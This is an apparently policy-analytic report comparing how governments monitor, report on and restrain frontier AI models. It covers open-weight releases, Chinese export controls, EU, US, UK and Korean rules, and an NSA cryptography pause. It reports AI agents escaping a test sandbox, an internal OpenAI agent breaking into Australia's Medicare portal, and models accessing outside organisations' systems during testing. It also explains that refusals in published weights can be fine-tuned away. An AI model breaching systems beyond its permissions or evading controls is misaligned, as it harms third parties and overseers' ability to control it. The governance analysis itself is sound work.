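Suppose the Hangzhou company publishes the model behind its chatbot, and a stranger abroad installs it on rented servers. The company has logs from its own chatbot but receives nothing from the stranger's copy, so it gets no alert when the stranger starts writing attack code. If a victim reports the attacks to the company, TC260's emergency guidelines call for containment, but the company can do very little to contain them. Suspending its own chatbot doesn't affect the copy, and the attacker has no account to close. The company can retrain the model and publish a corrected version, which careful users will probably install, but someone misusing the old version has no reason to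 switch. The company also doesn't know how many copies exist, so it would have to guess when grading the incident.

A company's safeguards may not last once it publishes a model's weights. The filters that screen questions and answers run on the company's servers and don't come with the weights. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but a user can train it a little further, on examples of compliant answers, until it stops refusing. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

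Outsiders such as security companies can still do some monitoring by working backwards from the victims, as the American firm CrowdStrike did in October 2026. Its researchers said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The finding helps other targets defend themselves, but it came too late to warn the first victims.

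Cloud companies may notice misuse too, because the largest models don't fit on ordinary computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most users have to rent a cluster of AI chips. Chinese officials can tell Alibaba what to look for among its customers, but they can't instruct a hosting company in Texas. Labs also publish smaller models, such as GLM-5.3 Flash from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3.

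### What openness gives testers and defenders

Public weights also let outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or hidden. A researcher can study the model's inner workings, repeat another team's test on exactly the same model, and remove its refusals to see what an attacker could get out of it. With a closed model, researchers would need the developer's permission for most of this.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company first tried leading American models, but their guardrails blocked the requests. Investigating an attack means reading and running attack code, which a cautious filter can easily mistake for an attack. Lawfare, an American website on law and security,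 quotes a company, apparently Hugging Face, as saying that a self-hosted open model let it do in hours what would usually take days. The company also kept its sensitive data on its own machines. Lawfare's contributors cite this as a reason for Washington not to ban foreign open-weight models outright.

TC260 discusses unreliable safety mechanisms in both closed and open models in item 2.1.1(b) of its Framework, version 3.0. For closed models, it objects that the vendor alone designs the safeguards, that their rules are opaque, that outsiders can hardly audit them, that users can't adjust them, and that they judge context poorly. For open models, it objects that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy.

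TC260 doesn't say which set of faults is worse, but they differ in how far a government can correct them. A regulator could order the vendor of a closed model to admit auditors, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have saved. The committee also calls these models "open-source" (开源), which overstates how open they are. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that most leading Chinese labs publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private. Outsiders can therefore test what a model does but can't check what it was trained on.

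### Why Beijing backs open release

The Chinese government has promoted open-source code since its 2021 five-year plan, arguing that sharing speeds up science and technology, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's journal. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi told delegates to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release, K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched web coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so.

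Influence abroad is the reason outside analysts give most often. In the DigiChina forum on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, described the popularity of Chinese open models as a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while there are no cheap, open American alternatives. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) makes a similar point about K3, which users can modify and which costs much less to run than the leading American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release widens the market for Chinese AI chips and spreads Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

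Open release also suits labs that are short of chips. They can't easily train their next model while serving millions of users, as Tech Policy Press notes, whereas people who download the weights supply their own hardware. The attention from an open release can also attract investors and staff.

Downloads of Chinese open models are weak evidence of dependence, because a foreign company that has the weights can keep using them if relations with China sour. It needs the Chinese lab only for the next version. A customer who pays for access through the lab's servers is much easier to cut off. Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, and Global Times put all downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion in 2026.

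Officials were already worried before Xi spoke. The Commerce Ministry had been leading talks since June on restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ran from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Nine days before the speech, one option at a meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai was to bar public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

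The motive for these talks is disputed. Rebecca Arcesati, in the same DigiChina forum, could not tell whether officials feared that models might misbehave or that valuable know-how was leaking abroad. In a Trivium China discussion on the Sinica Podcast, a speaker described the state as balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models, cybersecurity risk and controllability. Companies also have commercial doubts about open release. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist's contributor in May 2026 that their research team favoured it, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

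### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Ding and Anderson note that when Moonshot's K3 got out of its test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, it did not try to breach other companies' websites. An escape like this could lead the developer of a closed model to suspend access or add safeguards for everyone. Moonshot could not do that for copies of K3 people had already downloaded, because the weights were public. It later released Kimi K3.1 Pro with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones, which makes the new model safer but does not change the copies of K3 that people have kept.

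Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, then tested it before release. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the model scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, it ranked behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

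In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of these abilities. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also opened a site listing what it says are more than 2,400 security flaws found by its GLM models, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. The company offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights.

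Z.ai's restriction lasted only until it released the weights, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register permanently for their most capable hacking models.

By November other Chinese companies were more cautious. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to signals from the government, including an export ban the Commerce Ministry proposed in October. The proposed ban was probably one of several causes. Z.ai's delay came two months earlier, American companies were already restricting similar models, and closed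 models earn more money.

Once a model's weights are public, how easily an attacker can restore an ability depends heavily on how the lab reduced it. If the lab only taught the model to refuse, an attacker can train the refusal away. If the lab left the relevant skill out of the training, the attacker has to teach it from scratch, which takes data, expertise and computing power. Ding and Anderson describe reduced offensive abilities but not the methods used to reduce them, so their report doesn't show how long the reduction would last.

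### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and science ministry published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the ministries would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17. The public had until 15 November to comment. The bans and licence requirements are only a draft, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on the day of the announcement.

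The Commerce Ministry gives the official reasons in a Q&A reprinted by ITHome. It repeats Xi's aim of keeping AI always under human control. It warns, for example, that terrorists or other hostile groups could attack power grids, defence industries or government systems with AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection.

The proposed bans cover that technology, advanced agents for sensitive settings such as the military, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide, also lists technology that is at least 95% accurate at spotting deepfakes in data crossing China's borders.

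A general-purpose model would need a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a recognised evaluation.

The licence would cover the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. ChinaTalk reports that, by 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

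The top-ten condition is much looser, because a model can meet it on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, training efficiency or even safety. A model ranked eighth for safety could therefore need an export licence. The Straits Times described the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a class just below core data. ChinaTalk and *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, both treat important data as a separate ground for control. The ministry's description of the rules fits their reading better.

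The draft's effect depends on how a model reaches foreign users.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the lab's own servers: programming interface, website or app | Not an export of the model's technology |
| A light version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, and may be automatic |
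| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Weights published for anyone to download | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry promises to approve automatic licences almost as soon as a company reports the export (即报即出). *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, cautions that the licences are still a proposal and that companies can't yet rely on them.

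Companies must now register if they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk traces the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, which had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese authorities then had the sale reversed.

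DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration was evidently quick for them. DeepSeek has no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of the ranking condition or as a precaution.

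Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad headlined their briefing on the draft, in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, "not the end of open weight". The draft supports them, since it leaves published models alone and offers automatic licences for new ones. If the aim were to stop open release, the draft could easily have omitted that offer. The clearest exception is a model covered by the ban on malicious-code technology, which can't get a licence of any kind. Colville's summary of that item includes high success rates at attacking systems, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. The ban therefore gives labs a reason to remove those abilities before they publish, as a safety regulator would want.

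Critics think the licences may not stay automatic. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, in the Indian Express, argues that Beijing has created a veto over technology transfers while promising not to use it. Thorbecke likewise thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the outflow but is not doing so for now (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*). The Indian Express article adds that the list includes advanced chip design and clusters of 10,000 AI chips, which have no obvious misuse risk, and that selling access through Chinese servers keeps foreign customers dependent on China.

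The criticism is persuasive about chips and clusters. It is weaker on server access, which also lets a developer keep logs and cut off criminals. A government could want the same rule for safety or for leverage, so how officials handle the first refused application, if there ever is one, will be better evidence of their motive than the draft.

Registration is the most useful change for monitoring. Until October, a lab could publish a frontier model without telling any agency, and now the Commerce Ministry should hear of it beforehand. But the ministry's form, as ChinaTalk describes it, has fields for the recipient, the user and the end use, and a lab that posts its weights publicly can't fill them in truthfully. The ministry may get a useful list of releases, but it won't learn who has the models.

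An automatic licence also gives the ministry no time to assess the model. A refusal could make a difference only before publication, because the controls don't apply to weights that are already public. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives labs an incentive to publish large models before the final rules take effect.

### A standing centre and three tiers

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, find that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models, track how they spread, or detect back doors in foreign ones. They have proposed a body that could do the assessment. Zhang also co-wrote the *Science* article that praised China's exemption for open-source releases. According to AI Safety in China, the two don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that this could change quickly, for example after a jump in capabilities.

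Their answer is a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, in which companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods and standards. It would sort models by capability and by how far they could spread:

- limited dissemination risk, for models that are weak or have restricted distribution;
- medium dissemination risk, for models with both civilian and harmful uses whose distribution people can still control;
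- high dissemination risk, for very capable models that would pose serious threats in the hands of malicious actors.

The Tongji scheme's tiers suit the problem better than the export thresholds do because they would take a model's hacking ability into account. The thresholds' size test could miss a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and excellent hacking ability, but it would cover a harmless one with 2.1 trillion. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs that Beijing may adopt a similar system, which officials call "tiered governance" (分级管理).

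The middle tier is the hardest to apply, because nobody can control a model's distribution once its weights are public. In practice, the tier would have to mean release to a limited group, such as the security partners who used GLM-5.3 in its first two weeks. A model can also move up a tier after release, when somebody trains it further or connects it to better tools. The centre could warn people, but it couldn't recall the model. It would therefore need to see models before publication and have the authority to delay their release.

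### What staged release can secure

Z.ai lost little by delaying the release for two weeks, so under the cost-loss rule the delay was worthwhile even if serious misuse was unlikely. Its partners could look for dangerous behaviour while the company could still cancel the release, and software maintainers could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had access to it.

Two weeks is short for that purpose. Maintainers have to write each repair and users have to install it, which often takes factories and hospitals months. The work on safeguards may also have achieved less than the work on flaws, because an attacker with the weights can remove a safeguard but can't restore a repaired flaw on someone else's computer. Z.ai could have tied publication to results, for example by waiting until maintainers had repaired most of the serious flaws. A fixed period is easier to announce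 to customers but doesn't depend on how much danger remains.

New abilities usually used to appear first in closed models, which their developers could monitor, so defenders had some warning before open models caught up. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel put the performance gap between closed and open models at about 15% and expected it to keep closing. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym suggests that the warning period in cybersecurity is now very short, although one test is weak evidence for a whole field.

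Staging also works only if people can fix the danger in advance. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' biological abilities to reach a harmful level soon after their cyber abilities. A vaccine maker can't prepare for an unknown pathogen in two weeks, or even in six months. If a model could give real help in making one, publishing its weights at any stage would leave little protection, so the developer would have to keep them private, as Alibaba has done with its newest Qwen model. Outside researchers would then depend on whatever access the developer gave them, which is TC260's criticism of closed models.

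## How do other governments watch and restrain AI?

If a developer keeps a model private, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen, outsiders learn about its dangers only when the developer tells them or a law lets someone inspect it. Few governments have such a law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an annual event in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries had set up institutions, but fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment is based on what governments have published, so a country could still score well for a rule that nobody follows.

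| | Who must watch | Who must hear of an incident, and how fast | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of public services | CAC or sector regulator, in one to four hours, above set thresholds | Regulators, for public services |
| European Union | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | European Commission |
| California | Developers of frontier models | State emergency office, in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nobody, but the attorney general can seek fines |
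| US federal government | Companies that have agreed to | Nobody, by law | Nobody under an AI statute, but agencies make requests |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, mostly by agreement | Nobody, under AI-specific law | Nobody, under AI-specific law |
| South Korea | Developers of the largest models | Science ministry receives risk results, with no fixed deadline for incidents | Science ministry, if a company breaks the law |
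| Australia | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet, with a regulator planned |

China has by far the shortest reporting deadline, but the countdown starts only once damage has passed a threshold. The other governments differ mainly in whether companies must report anything before that point.

### The European Union's qualified alerts

The EU has the widest legal powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export controls. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model during training, while a Chinese company first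 contacts the CAC when it prepares to serve the public.

Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

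Article 90 is the closest legal equivalent to the "early warning" in Xi's sentence. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. It can also report a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class but that its developer hasn't declared. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model through a programming interface or the source code, and ultimately require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

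The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion to alert the Commission, so it can act before anyone is hurt. But developers hold most of the evidence. The experts may ask the Commission to request documents, which helps only if they already have some idea of what to look for. The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to, and the law requires no public announcement, so a hospital using the model might not hear about the alert.

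In 2026, EU legislators delayed some AI rules through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In practice, this also delayed the incident reports that makers of these systems must file. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, which are the strongest powers in the table, took effect on 2 August 2026, about four months ago.

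### State law and federal requests in the United States

In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites this to show how far the politics of AI regulation have shifted, since the federal government now opposes attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

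California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Chinese rules require nothing comparable for a model used only inside the company.

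SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury from the theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if nobody has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline, due to start in 2027.

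California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it counts as large. A developer that cared only about money might well keep quiet about a danger. Public exposure is probably a stronger deterrent, and the law makes it more likely by protecting employees who report dangers.

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to submit. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024. On 29 September 2026 the White House added an accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised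 working with companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no dates for several controls until 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards in place, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. They also promised a process to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the White House statement includes no penalty for a missed date.

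Congress has been working on firmer rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made developers with over $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. It also contained a voluntary federal testing programme and a three-year ban on state laws about AI model development, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier AI separately as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

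Three major US proposals were under consideration by early December, and none has become law. The AI policy newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. They would also leave stricter state laws in force, dropping the idea of a ban on state rules.

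US proposals differ in how early the government would step in. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when a model does something unintended to a third party, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

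A government's power to block models depends on its ability to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal check before release and concluded that it would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also noted that with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If testers fell behind, officials would have to either delay every launch or let models through unchecked, and they would face strong pressure to let them through.

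### Britain tests and South Korea legislates

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known government tester outside the United States. Developers give it access to models before release, and it can advise them but can't order changes. The institute didn't need Moonshot to give it access to Kimi K3, the model that escaped its sandbox, because the weights were public.

The institute's main advantage is its funding. ADM+S's *Red warning light*, an article from an Australian research centre, puts the institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at about A$460 million. Australia's own AI Safety Institute has A$29.4 million over four years. The institute can still issue warnings without legal powers, and the K3 finding soon became public. But it learns about closed models only from companies that cooperate, and those may not be the companies that most need testing.

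South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a general AI law of the kind China has postponed. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

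On paper this is much like Xi's three instruments, but it has little force so far. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised to impose none for at least a year. If even the largest Chinese models fell short of that threshold in October, few Korean ones can have reached it. For now, the law will affect most Korean companies mainly through its other duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI.

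### An agent in the Medicare portal

Australia had no AI statute and not much of a testing body when an AI agent broke into one of its government websites. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards that public models have, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

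| 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on the 19th in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |
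| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI and cybersecurity bodies learn of it | 93 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the report from a public inbox to its AI Safety Institute. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the inbox was prone to hoaxes. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email arrived.

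On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", partly for security. Some delay is justified, because announcing a security flaw before the owner has fixed it makes it easier for others to exploit. But for the same reason, OpenAI should tell the owner at once.

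On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown vulnerability and got into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a goal in a hacking test, according to the law firm Sibenco. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies chose when to disclose. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that in October they told the Australian parliament they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents.

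OpenAI broke no Australian law by staying silent, and probably none by the breach itself. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Most hacking offences require intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend the breach. Australia requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), but that rule is aimed at the victims of break-ins. If it had also covered the developer of the intruding bot, OpenAI would have had to send its email at least 26 days earlier.

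It would not have shortened the first 55. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it was not watching its own agent closely enough at the time. Australia's systems missed the breach too. A reporting deadline starts when a company learns of a breach, and a company that monitors less is less likely to learn of one. A law would therefore have to require monitoring as well.

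Existing laws elsewhere might also have missed the breach. SB 53 counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and its deception clause covers models that deceive their developer, whereas this agent got around a third party's blocks. The EU's five-day deadline could apply if the breach was "serious", but it is doubtful that an internal research model would count, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. Chinese rules put the duty on whoever operates the affected network and set thresholds that a portal with no personal data would be unlikely to reach. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not have helped because OpenAI never planned to release the agent. Of the three American proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits the case best because it would place evaluators inside companies.

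A broader definition could produce more reports than the agency can handle. If one agent run in a million gets around a block and a company makes two billion runs, a duty to report every instance would produce 2,000 reports, nearly all trivial. The agency receiving them took a day and a half to notice a single email. The law would have to limit the duty to serious cases, such as an agent entering someone else's system without permission.

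On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents "rapidly". The review also suggested making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties, an incentive that Chinese rules also offer.

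None of this is binding yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published review recommends that officials consider time-bound reporting but sets no rule or start date, and the legislation is due in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

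### The encryption warning

The next case moved much faster and at a much higher level. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers don't share the weaknesses. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

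On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and spies abroad, had already issued a public warning calling for an immediate speed-up of the same switch. Eight technology companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA and two other bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

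The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start long before anyone can break it. Many people still thought they contradicted each other. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical, but rumours were circulating about a related mathematical breakthrough. Bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity shares jumped, and an American official had to tell people they didn't need to hoard food. As with the OpenClaw alerts, recipients weren't given even a rough probability, so they guessed, and this time their guesses moved markets within days. Officials had a reason to be vague, because naming the algorithm would have told attackers where to look.

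The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Without his confirmation, the public would have had only the word of two companies and the agency working with them.

The US government seems to have gone beyond asking for information. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA didn't immediately respond to questions about this from the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026), VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory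 regime".

A Turkish summary of that story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, reports that Google received the request too. The three companies had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing on the relevant mathematics much faster than expected, and might be close to breaking current encryption if given enough computing power. The NSA then asked for the pause because the Trump administration wanted it. According to the summary, the NSA also reviews unreleased models more widely than the public knew, and occasionally slows the development of some.

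Outsiders don't know which companies complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and it quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this to mean that the testing continues. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. These measures could be a compromise with the NSA or simply good practice.

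Control without a statute worked better here than in the Medicare case in one important way, because officials heard of the danger before anyone exploited it. The companies already had contacts with the government's testers and depend on the same encryption as everyone else. In the Medicare case, the victim was a foreign agency, and OpenAI had no such channel to it. A voluntary system seems to work best between parties that already deal with each other and share an interest in the outcome.

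Its costs are harder to see. The companies are withholding their "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders can't check what "promptly" meant. In Australia, a senator's request to the government produced a timeline of the Medicare breach that was precise to the minute. An informal request also has no published criteria and no appeal. On 5 December the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed" in the White House accord. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the administration may find such a reminder hard to ignore, but it doesn't apply to those that never signed the accord.

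The same administration that opposes robust regulation thus appears to be slowing particular models, which is a stronger intervention than anything in SB 53. This intervention can be defended as a quick response to a danger that no legislature foresaw. It also resembles the private contact with companies that Chinese regulators often rely on, and it creates the same problem, since companies can't plan for rules that aren't published.

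### What companies object to

Companies have objected most openly in Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They said unclear, overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The Digital Omnibus later gave companies much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, but none for the most capable models.

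In the United States, many companies object to 50 sets of state rules. A developer could soon have 15 days to report an incident in California, 72 hours in New York and anything from two to fifteen days in Europe, with a different definition of an incident in each. The Great American AI Act's ban on state laws was meant to solve this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the ban was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good overall. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and the labour movement.

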